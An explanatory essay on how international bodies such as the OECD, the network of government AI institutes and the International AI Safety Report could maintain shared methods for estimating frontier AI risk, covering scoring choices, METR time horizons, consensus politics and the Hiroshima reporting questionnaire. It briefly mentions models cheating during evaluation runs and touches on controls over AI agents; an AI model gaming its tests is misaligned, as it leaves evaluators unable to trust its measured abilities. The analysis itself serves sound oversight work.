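# International bodies as keepers of shared methods for estimating frontier AI risk

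## What keeping a shared risk method involves, and how agreement among governments could help or weaken it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and before releasing a new model, most of these companies try to find out whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Each company uses its own method. If one reports that its model has not reached a dangerous level of ability and another reports that its model has, an outsider often cannot tell whether the models differ in ability or the companies just measured it differently.

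One proposed remedy is a common risk method with an international body in charge of it. A risk method covers every step from describing a harm, through tests and judgement, to stating how large the risk is. The body is the method's keeper, which owns the text, settles disputes about it and issues new versions. The purpose is comparability, which means that any difference between two results comes from the systems and not from how people measured them.

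Three international efforts come closest to keeping a shared risk method. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary questionnaire through which organisations report on how they apply the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Government AI institutes run joint tests and write guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific evidence on what the most capable systems can do and the dangers they pose. All three depend on governments, and an old worry about international agreements is that a text every government must accept will require no more than the least willing one allows.

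### The parts of a risk method

A risk method has six parts, which one example of harm can illustrate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a passage from Meta's safety framework that describes the harm as an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta then names an ability that would make this possible, namely solving complex "capture the flag" challenges (contests in which a hacker must find a hidden piece of text in a computer system) at a professional level.

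The test is a set of tasks for the model to attempt. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the test shows what the model can do, since a model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed once it can run code and read its own error messages. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, says that METR's staff do this on a small practice set of tasks, where they choose the software that connects the model to its tools, before moving to the larger set used for the score. Scoring turns the runs into a number, which requires deciding how many attempts to allow, how much computing to use on each, and how to treat a run in which the model cheated.

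A threshold is a level of capability or risk that triggers a stated action, such as tighter security before release. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine company policies contain capability thresholds. Few of these thresholds include numbers. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met when models improve by a full generation (OpenAI's example is from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

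In the last step, someone combines the test results with knowledge of the safeguards and likely attackers to judge how much risk remains overall. Companies can reach different judgements even when their test scores agree. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) whose frameworks indicate that they weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models. On that basis, two firms with equally capable models can reach opposite conclusions, because the second to release adds almost no risk beyond what the first already added.

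### One model, two results

A difference in scoring is enough to make results incomparable. Two developers might test the same model, which solves a certain hacking task 20% of the time when it gets one attempt. Developer A allows one attempt and reports 20%. Developer B allows five independent attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so developer B reports 67%. If the risk threshold is 50%, the model is above it by developer B's scoring but below it by developer A's. Four attempts would also put the model above the threshold (59%), but three would not (49%).

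Neither developer has made a mistake. Allowing five attempts is sensible if an attacker can fail unnoticed and try again, as with a stolen file, but one attempt is more realistic if the first failure sets off an alarm. The right number depends on how the harm is described, so a keeper that standardises the scoring must also standardise the descriptions of harm.

An outsider can use the formula to convert developer A's figure into developer B's for a single task with independent attempts, but generally not for a set of tasks. METR reports that on tasks which take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the agent succeeds on the mixed tasks in 50% of attempts. The one-attempt average across all the tasks is then also 50%, and the formula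 predicts 97% for five attempts. The true figure is about 66%, because extra attempts help only on the mixed third. A keeper therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance or get developers to hand over their results for each task.

### What developers have committed to so far

A test result must also be compared with a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk that the developer is willing to accept. Developers have done very little to define theirs. In work done at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores run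 from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three headings and another did it for governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

On defining a risk tolerance, every company scored below 25%. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of the severity and probability of harm, and none documented a process for setting one. The partial tolerances that do exist differ widely. xAI's misuse threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Even if the two companies ran identical tests and scored them identically, they would be comparing the results with financial thresholds that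 differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

The study acknowledges most of its limits. It scored documents, so a company with good practices but little documentation does badly, and it scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. SaferAI also helped one of the twelve companies, the Emirati firm G42, write its framework, and G42 came third overall. Other scorers reach different results. Meta and Google DeepMind score almost the same in this study, at 21% and 20%, while the rating project AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study attributes the gap to differences in what each project counts, so ratings of the frameworks are hard to compare, as the frameworks themselves are.

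Some of the frameworks have since changed. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic released a substantially updated version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. For the Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The panel's best grade for a safety framework was a B−, for Anthropic. The Institute credits five companies with fuller frameworks but finds that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and it recommends that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable. The panel's grades don't show whether the scores on risk tolerance have changed, but they suggest that the gap remained in mid-2026.

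### The keeper's work

The keeper of a shared method first has to draft it. Much of the drafting consists of settling the choices on which developers A and B differed: attempts, tools, computing budget and the baseline for comparison. The keeper must then maintain the method indefinitely. METR has done this on a small scale since March 2025 with one prominent measure, the time horizon. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR's staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the AI on the same tasks, fit a curve of the AI's success against human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

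Updating a shared method while keeping its results comparable with earlier ones is difficult. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured under the old version. Some of the missing models were no longer publicly available, others needed major changes to the software around them, and others had been too far from the frontier at release to matter for the trend. New versions of a shared method will break comparisons with the past unless the keeper arranges continued access to old models. The keeper also has to fix ordinary errors, as METR did in March 2026 when it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

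Disputes over a method are often between two defensible choices. For most tasks, METR calculates the human completion time from successful attempts only. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%. If a threshold were set at a particular time horizon, this choice could determine which models cross it. Someone has to decide which approach to use, preferably before a company's release depends on the answer.

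Checking use means finding out whether developers follow the method. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), even though it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues note that without independent auditing, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has strong practices but sparse documentation, or detailed commitments but poor follow-through.

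Keeping a shared method also involves replacing old tests. When the best models nearly always succeed on a test, it can no longer separate them, and its estimates become less certain even before that point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a March 2026 post by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, gives the time-horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Two months later, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

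### Why governments might do it better

Keeping a shared risk method doesn't strictly require a government, and METR is a private body. But it does require someone other than the developers, because a company that keeps its own method can change the thresholds when a product reaches them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber abilities, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them. The Future of Life Institute likewise concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approach a danger threshold.

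The first argument for governments in particular is legitimacy. Deciding how many deaths, at what probability, a society should accept in return for a useful technology is a political question, and neither a company nor a charity has a mandate to answer it for everyone. Companies currently seek little outside guidance on their risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues gave almost every company framework a score of 0% on this criterion.

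Governments also have information that developers lack. The danger of a capability depends on who might use it and what they already have, and much of what is known about weapons programmes and hostile hackers is classified. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on tracking outside conditions like these. A government institute could use secret information to set a threshold without disclosing that information, but outsiders could not check the reasoning. States also rarely share such secrets with every member of an international body.

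A single method used across many jurisdictions would also remove duplicate testing, provided governments can agree on it. Developers sell the same model in many countries at once, and lawmakers have begun to build on developers' frameworks. Companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework, and a California law, SB-53, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Without a common method, a developer may have to run several sets of tests with incompatible results, and countries too small to build a testing programme get little they can use.

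### The law of the least ambitious program

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave the pessimistic view its best-known form in a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. If a measure needs the agreement of every significant party, and each party judges it separately from their other dealings, joint action will go no further than what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". This is the law of the least ambitious program. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace it to three assumptions. First, decisions need the consent of every state they apply to (a consensus rule, under which any member can block a text). Second, states choose positions by the consequences they expect. Third, each state cares only about its own gains, so it will not accept a burden for another's sake.

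In a simple example of the least-ambitious-member problem, five governments are writing a common method whose strictness can range from 0 to 10. Each wants the method to be as strict as possible up to its own maximum and will block anything stricter. The maximums are 10, 8, 7, 6 and 2. Under a consensus rule, the governments agree on 2, and they would do so even if the other four maximums were all 10.

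Underdal thought the law had exceptions. Arguments, payments or political pressure can shift a reluctant government. In 1998 Underdal added that only pivotal states, those an agreement cannot do without, hold a veto in practice. This matters for frontier AI because few countries host its developers. A government with no frontier company could stay out with little effect on the method's coverage, but if the United States or China stayed out, the method would fail to serve much of its purpose.

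Hovi and Sprinz accept the law's logic but argue that it applies to fewer cases. They point out that many international bodies vote, including some that run environmental agreements, the field to which scholars most often apply the law. They also question Underdal's assumption that each state goes its own way when talks fail. In an established organisation, the existing text often stays in force instead, and a consensus rule then protects that text, whether it is strict or lax. Suppose the five governments already have a text at 6. The member at 2 would like to weaken it but needs the consent of the other four.

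Their clearest case is from the European Union. From the late 1980s, the European Court of Justice and the European Commission gave individuals stronger means of enforcing European law. At the treaty conference of 1996–97, the United Kingdom and several other governments proposed limiting the Court's powers, but the proposal failed because it needed unanimity.

Even the order of voting can matter. Suppose two governments can each veto a reform. One prefers a strict reform and the other a mild one, but both prefer either to no reform. If the strict reform comes up first, the government that prefers the mild one can veto it, knowing that the other will then accept the mild one. If the mild reform comes up first, the other government can veto it for the same reason, and the strict one passes. Whoever sets the agenda, often a secretariat, therefore has some influence over the outcome.

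The European case transfers only partly to a risk method. Hovi and Sprinz say that the existing text stays in place mainly where members cannot in practice leave. Governments could leave a voluntary method with almost no difficulty, unlike the EU. Underdal's prediction seems more likely to hold for a first agreement, which has no earlier text to fall back on.

### Voting, optional tiers and delegation

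Governments have tried various ways to avoid the problem in bank capital rules, greenhouse gas inventories and other fields. The next paragraphs apply three of them to the example.

If four votes out of five are enough, the text rises to 6, the strictest level that four members accept. Qualified-majority voting has broken deadlocks before. EU talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity in the late 1980s, and an ambitious rule became possible once the decision moved to majority voting. But governments use their right to vote sparingly. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of environmental agreements, where unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of the rules that members follow in practice. Qualified majorities make up 22% of the formal rules and 8% of those followed in practice. One likely reason is that an outvoted government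 may not apply the result.

Optional higher tiers avoid that confrontation. Suppose all five governments accept a floor of 2 and can choose to commit to a stricter tier at 6. Four join, and average strictness is (4 × 6 + 2) / 5 = 5.2. Setting the tier too high lowers the average because fewer governments join. At 7, three would join and the average would fall to 5.0. At 10, only one would join and the average would be 3.6.

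| Arrangement | Strictness for each member | Average | Whose results are comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | All five |
| Four-fifths vote, everyone complies | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | All five |
| Four-fifths vote, outvoted member does nothing | 6, 6, 6, 6, 0 | 4.8 | Four |
| Floor of 2, optional tier at 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 2 | 5.2 | Four at the higher level |
| No common text, each at its own maximum | 10, 8, 7, 6, 2 | 6.6 | None |

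The bottom row shows that average strictness can be misleading. If five governments each went to their own limit, they would be stricter on average than under any common text, but nobody could compare their results. They might also do less alone than they would alongside others. Adding tiers moves the arrangement towards that row. A keeper can keep all five comparable at the basic level by having members of the higher tier also run and publish the floor's tests.

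A related idea is to choose the members before seeking consensus. *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (Victor, 2006) accepts Underdal's law and proposes limiting key climate agreements to the most important countries. In the example, consensus among the four keener governments gives 6. Leaving out the fifth works well if it hosts no frontier developer, but badly if it hosts a large one.

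When governments delegate to experts, they agree once on a mandate, and a technical body then writes and revises the tests without seeking approval each time. In the European case above, a court and a commission went further than some governments liked, and those governments could not muster the unanimity to stop them. Delegation suits only some parts of a risk method. Specialists can claim authority over how many attempts to allow a model, or when a test has stopped separating good models from better ones, but not over how many deaths should count as intolerable. An expert body that set that number alone would give up the legitimacy that was the first reason for involving governments.

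### Version lag

Agreement takes time under any decision rule, and the systems under test keep changing. Version lag is the number of months between two versions of a method. Because a given lag matters more when AI improves faster, it is also useful to measure it in doublings of capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A lag of L months is therefore L / 3.6 doublings, during which the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/3.6). The horizon rises roughly threefold in six months (1.7 doublings), tenfold in a year (3.3 doublings) and a hundredfold in two years (6.7 doublings). By Cotra's account, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, so an annual revision that once lagged by about two doublings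 now lags by more than three.

This is a rough measure. The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If the November figure is equally robust, a year's lag corresponds to growth of between 8 and 13 times. The horizons used to calculate the doubling time are less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

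The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can reflect different increases in task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

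The tasks behind METR's measure are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic marking. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from that measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times longer than the real-work ones, and OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October. A doubling on software tasks also does not imply a doubling in the danger from biological weapons. The number of months since the text was last revised is exact, but the number of doublings is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate of how far software skills have moved in that time.

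Hovi and Sprinz's reassurance has a weakness. They discuss the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's 1988 argument that existing policies fit less and less well as circumstances change, while unanimity lets any single member who still prefers them keep them in place. A consensus rule can stop a reluctant government from weakening a strict method, but the method can still become outdated. If the member at 2 can delay the next revision for a year, it doesn't have to propose a laxer text. Voting and delegation help here only if they cover revisions as well as the first draft, and an optional tier helps only if its members can update it without the fifth government's consent.

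## The OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct

On paper, the OECD framework is closer to a shared method with a keeper than either of the other two efforts. One organisation maintains the text in numbered versions, and the second has already replaced the first. But the text is a questionnaire about how organisations manage risk and contains no tests, so any comparability has to come from asking everyone the same questions.

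### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) trace the code's history in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for two Washington research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That December, the G7's digital ministers adopted a package that included a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and helping to develop technical standards.

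At that point nobody had a systematic way of telling who followed the code. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 committed to monitoring the code's use, and it turned to the OECD for a way to do so. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the OECD drafted a questionnaire with G7 members and outside experts, then tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries. These included developers of advanced systems, large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that specialise in AI auditing. After more editing, partly to avoid duplicating other frameworks, the OECD and the G7 launched the questionnaire on 7 February 2025.

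The framework's stated aims were transparency, the spread of good practice and the "comparability of risk mitigation measures". The last aim matters for judging the framework because its defenders sometimes write as if comparison had never been a goal. The intended respondents were also fairly clear at first. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) describes the framework as aimed specifically at organisations developing the most advanced AI systems.

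### Making a report

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, which cover risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content labelling, safety research and benefits for society. Most of the questions are open, with no limit on the length of the answer. The first section is the closest to a risk method. In it, an organisation explains how it classifies risks, how it tests whether a system is fit to leave development, and whether it uses quantitative or qualitative measures of risk, "and if yes, with what caveats". The OECD asks whether an organisation publishes its test results but does not ask for the results themselves.

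In *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, the OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours. The reporting organisation confirms that its answers are accurate, and the OECD publishes them in full. Under the OECD's participation rules, the secretariat checks that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it does not assess the substance of the answers. Organisations that report may appear under a "HAIP brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

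The rules let the OECD ask for supporting information, which it will not publish, and delist an organisation that lets more than a year pass between reports or whose conduct does not match its answers. Because the secretariat does not check the substance of those answers, the OECD depends on outsiders to notice a mismatch.

To take part, an organisation must be based in a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers cannot report. Bogen and colleagues also count 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process through its "Friends Group" but whose organisations are ineligible, though three may qualify through their EU membership. The 13 include the United Arab Emirates, where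 the developer G42 is based. China's absence is the larger gap, because it is one of the two countries whose participation matters most for a shared method.

### The first cycle

By late November 2025 the OECD had received 24 reports. Nine came from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones. Canadian and German organisations submitted two apiece, and South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark accounted for the other four. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

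The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, with a median of 17.5 based on the page counts in Bogen and colleagues' appendix. Microsoft's was the longest. OpenAI's had 30 pages, Google's 28, Amazon's 23 and Anthropic's 10. The report from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea had 14.

Differences in subject made the reports harder to compare than differences in length did. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with documentation of specific models, and one concentrated on specific models. Because only 11 organisations documented specific models, a reader can compare how two organisations treat particular models in at most 55 of the 276 possible pairs, or one in five. The reports also differed in perspective, with eight organisations answering mainly as developers of AI, six mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use), and the rest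 mixing the two or doing something else.

Bogen and colleagues found that organisations described their red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, but seldom gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures. Most did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" and so invited a yes followed by generalities. They also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which could have said the most, sometimes gave less detail and referred readers to their own documents.

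The study drew on all 24 reports, earlier analyses, interviews with people who had designed or used the framework, and a survey with 110 responses. Respondents answered between 8 and 20 questions, depending on how well they knew the framework. The authors recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so the survey is useful for finding ideas and complaints but not for estimating how common they are. The findings about length and subject are firmer because anyone can check them against public documents. Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors and that one author has since joined Amazon Web Services.

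The OECD published its own analysis of 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025, having originally promised insights for June. Its summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, is more favourable than the Brookings study. The OECD found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that larger technology firms tended to concentrate on society-wide risks and to have more advanced ways of evaluating them. Several participants said the exercise had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. The OECD also acknowledged that comparability was "sometimes limited". It does not verify submissions, so its finding about larger firms rests on what those firms write. They may well evaluate risk better, but their reports may also look more advanced because they employ more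 people who know how to describe risk.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a post on the OECD's website that shares its main title with the Brookings study, reports on interviews that University of Tokyo researchers held with 11 of the first 19 participants, most of them Japanese companies and four of them American. The companies wrote for at least five audiences, including regulators, business customers and their own staff. Some did not know whether to describe particular models or company policy. Others, including companies that work with small language models, valued that vagueness because it let them take part. A report written for a regulator will differ from one written for students looking for a job, for reasons that have little to do with risk.

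### Two answers to the same question

The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed on the same evening in April 2025 illustrate this. Question 1(e) in the first version of the questionnaire comes closest to addressing risk methods, because it covers the measures an organisation uses to evaluate risk and the limitations of those measures.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) names three quantitative measures: how often the company's systems flag outputs, scores for output quality, and differences in performance between demographic groups. It also names qualitative measures, such as expert judgement. The answer contains no values for any measure. OpenAI cautions that some harms are hard to quantify, that a model's behaviour can change after fine-tuning, and that a risk that is acceptable in one product may be too high in another.

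Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the part about risk measures with one sentence referring the reader to two sections of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages on its safety practices. Of the report's 39 answers, 36 refer the reader to the hub for some or all of the information.

A reader can learn a little by comparing the two reports. Both companies say they use incident reports to identify risks, and both describe or point to some form of outside testing. OpenAI's report also explains its two capability levels. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before the company develops it further. Anthropic has a comparable policy, which readers can find through the links in its report.

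The two companies' reports do not show whether they would rate the same model the same way. Neither answer to 1(e) covers how many attempts a model gets at a task, which tools it can use or what score would cross a threshold. A report can also omit facts that the company has published elsewhere. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but the company left those figures out when the OECD asked how it defines unreasonable risk.

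By linking to its documents, Anthropic can keep one set up to date and avoid paraphrasing them on every form it receives. But this makes changes harder to follow over time, because a reader who opens the links in 2027 may find something other than what Anthropic meant in April 2025. OpenAI's longer answer at least preserves what the company was willing to say at that time.

### Whether to rank the reports

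The standard questionnaire and public answers made scoring an obvious next step. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, the university's researchers presented a draft scoring system, and several participants strongly objected. They feared that simple rankings would discourage organisations from taking part and lead those that did to focus on looking good. In the summary of its own analysis, the OECD records the same objection and writes that ranking "could penalise honesty".

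The worry about honesty is reasonable as long as nobody verifies the answers. Suppose one company reports that a fifth of the attacks in its last red-teaming exercise succeeded, while another writes that its red teaming is rigorous. Someone scoring the companies on safety would probably put the first one lower, although it has told readers more. Scoring them on how much they disclose would reverse the order, but it would also reward volume. The problem disappears only if someone can check what the second company's attackers found.

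Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may also resist stronger comparison because it could expose gaps in their practices relative to their peers. But a company with good practices gets little credit for reporting as long as outsiders cannot tell its report from a weaker one.

The best defence of the framework is that the G7 and the OECD built it to document practice, so it is unfair to fault it for not scoring anyone. Bogen and colleagues largely accept this, describing it as a tool for recording and comparing approaches, not for evaluating how well they work. The form takes an afternoon to complete, so it could hardly do more. To score companies seriously, the OECD would need technical staff, access to models and permission from its members to criticise their companies in public. Getting a company to write down who may stop a release is also useful, even if nobody grades the answer.

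This defence justifies the OECD's decision not to score reports, but it is less convincing on comparison, which was one of the framework's stated aims. The decision also doesn't prevent others from ranking developers. The Future of Life Institute already grades several of the same companies by its own criteria, and in its 2026 index it urges OpenAI to end its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. If the OECD declines to score reports, private groups will go on grading developers, often with worse information than an intergovernmental body could demand.

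### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It had tested the new version with organisations from seven countries. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft says it contributed through an informal OECD-led task force and still regards the lack of consistent measurement as a major gap in the field. The OECD (2026) presents the revision mainly as a way to bring in more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones.

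The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups. An organisation begins by stating whether it develops models, builds applications on them or deploys them, and symbols beside each question show which roles it is for. Deployers have the fewest questions, with 22. Tick-boxes replace many of the open questions, and there are fields for naming tools and metrics, which organisations can pick from an OECD catalogue.

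The first version did not mention agents, meaning AI systems that can plan and act with some independence. An organisation that develops or deploys them now has to indicate how it controls them, for instance by limiting the tools an agent can use, requiring human approval for sensitive actions or keeping logs. It can also select "Not currently implemented", which makes it easier to admit a gap.

Several changes concern frontier risk directly. Question 1A covers the thresholds at which an organisation would consider a severe risk "unreasonable" without adequate measures against it. Question 2.A covers the decision to deploy a system, including who has authority, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place. If OpenAI answered it fully, readers would learn who can override the Safety Advisory Group. Organisations also state whether any government AI institutes took part in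 their testing. The OECD still does not ask for test scores.

### Pledges and reports

When the OECD announced version 2.0, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. The list of pledges published on 29 May included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The OECD's list of reports as of 30 November 2026 shows that a pledge was a poor predictor of who would report.

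| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Pledged by 29 May 2026 | New report by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | Apparently |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025, so by the end of November 2026 the company had passed the 12-month limit in the participation rules. Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged had published a new report by then.

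The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page still lists the next analytical review, which will cover reports received by 1 September 2026, as forthcoming. The first review came out a little over five months after the first reporting deadline, so at the same pace the second would come out in February 2027. Until it does, there is no systematic evidence on whether the new questions have produced better answers.

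### Wider participation or better comparison

Version 2.0 can be read as the OECD giving up depth on frontier risk to attract more participants. The list of reports offers some support for this reading. It shows 35 reports for 2026, up from 25 in the first cycle (the 24 that Bogen and colleagues studied and a late one from Infosys). Nineteen of the 35 come from newcomers. Ten of the newcomers are French, including the Paris transport operator RATP. No French organisation reported in the first cycle, and France held the G7 presidency in 2026. The nine developers in the table submitted five reports in each cycle, so their share of all reports fell from 20% to 14%.

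The questionnaire itself does not fit so well with the idea that the OECD traded depth for breadth, because it now has more questions on severe risk and they are more specific. The first cycle was also already broad, as the preparatory school's report shows. The role symbols are a weaker point, since only one question, on the sources of training data, is for model developers alone. A company training one of the world's most capable models therefore answers almost the same questions as a firm building an application on top of it, and neither has to give a test result. The OECD has made the form easier for small organisations without making it much more demanding for the largest.

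Structured questions should make reports easier to compare, at least on companies' practices. If an open answer doesn't mention outside testers, the company might have none, or nobody might have thought to mention them. An unticked box for outside testing is more informative. Ticks are also easy to count, and each is a definite claim that a journalist or customer could disprove if it were false.

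But a tick reveals very little about how much testing a company did. A company that gives outside experts six weeks with a model and switches off its safeguards for them can tick "Independent third-party red teaming", and so can one that hires a consultant for an afternoon. The extra question about government institutes would distinguish the two if the six-week testers came from an institute, but it would not distinguish six weeks of institute testing from six hours. Version 2.0 can therefore show that two companies carry out the same kind of test, but not whether their results are comparable. Comparisons with the first cycle also become harder, because someone would have to convert the written answers from 2025 into ticks.

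On balance, version 2.0 probably makes practices easier to compare, and it brings in many new organisations without dropping content on frontier risk. However, it still does not let readers compare risk itself. The visible resistance to going further comes mostly from the reporting organisations, which can leave at any time. This resembles the least-ambitious-member problem, with companies instead of governments as the reluctant members.

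### Fifteen months between versions

The version lag between the two launches was 15.7 months. At METR's latest estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI time horizons would have doubled 4.4 times in that period, a twentyfold increase. Progress was probably slower for part of that time. At the 2019–2025 pace of a little under two doublings a year, time horizons would have doubled about 2.5 times, roughly a sixfold increase.

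A questionnaire goes out of date more slowly than a test. Asking who can stop a release is as useful now as it was in February 2025, whereas a set of hacking tasks from that month would probably be too easy for the best current models. But the questionnaire still fell behind on agents. Companies were putting them into wide use during those 15 months, and the OECD had no standard way of asking how companies controlled them.

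Participants in the first cycle suggested revising the questionnaire every year. Bogen and colleagues propose a stable core of questions, which would keep reports comparable over time, and separate modules that the OECD could update more often. They also suggest that a major change to a system, such as a large jump in capability or a serious incident, could trigger a new report. Current reporting is far less responsive. OpenAI's first report appeared on 15 April 2025 and its second on 2 October 2026, more than 17 months later.

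## Joint testing by the network of government AI institutes

The OECD collects companies' descriptions of how they test their models, whereas the Network's members run tests themselves. They ran three rounds of joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, and their reports give unusually direct evidence of how much a model's score depends on who tests it.

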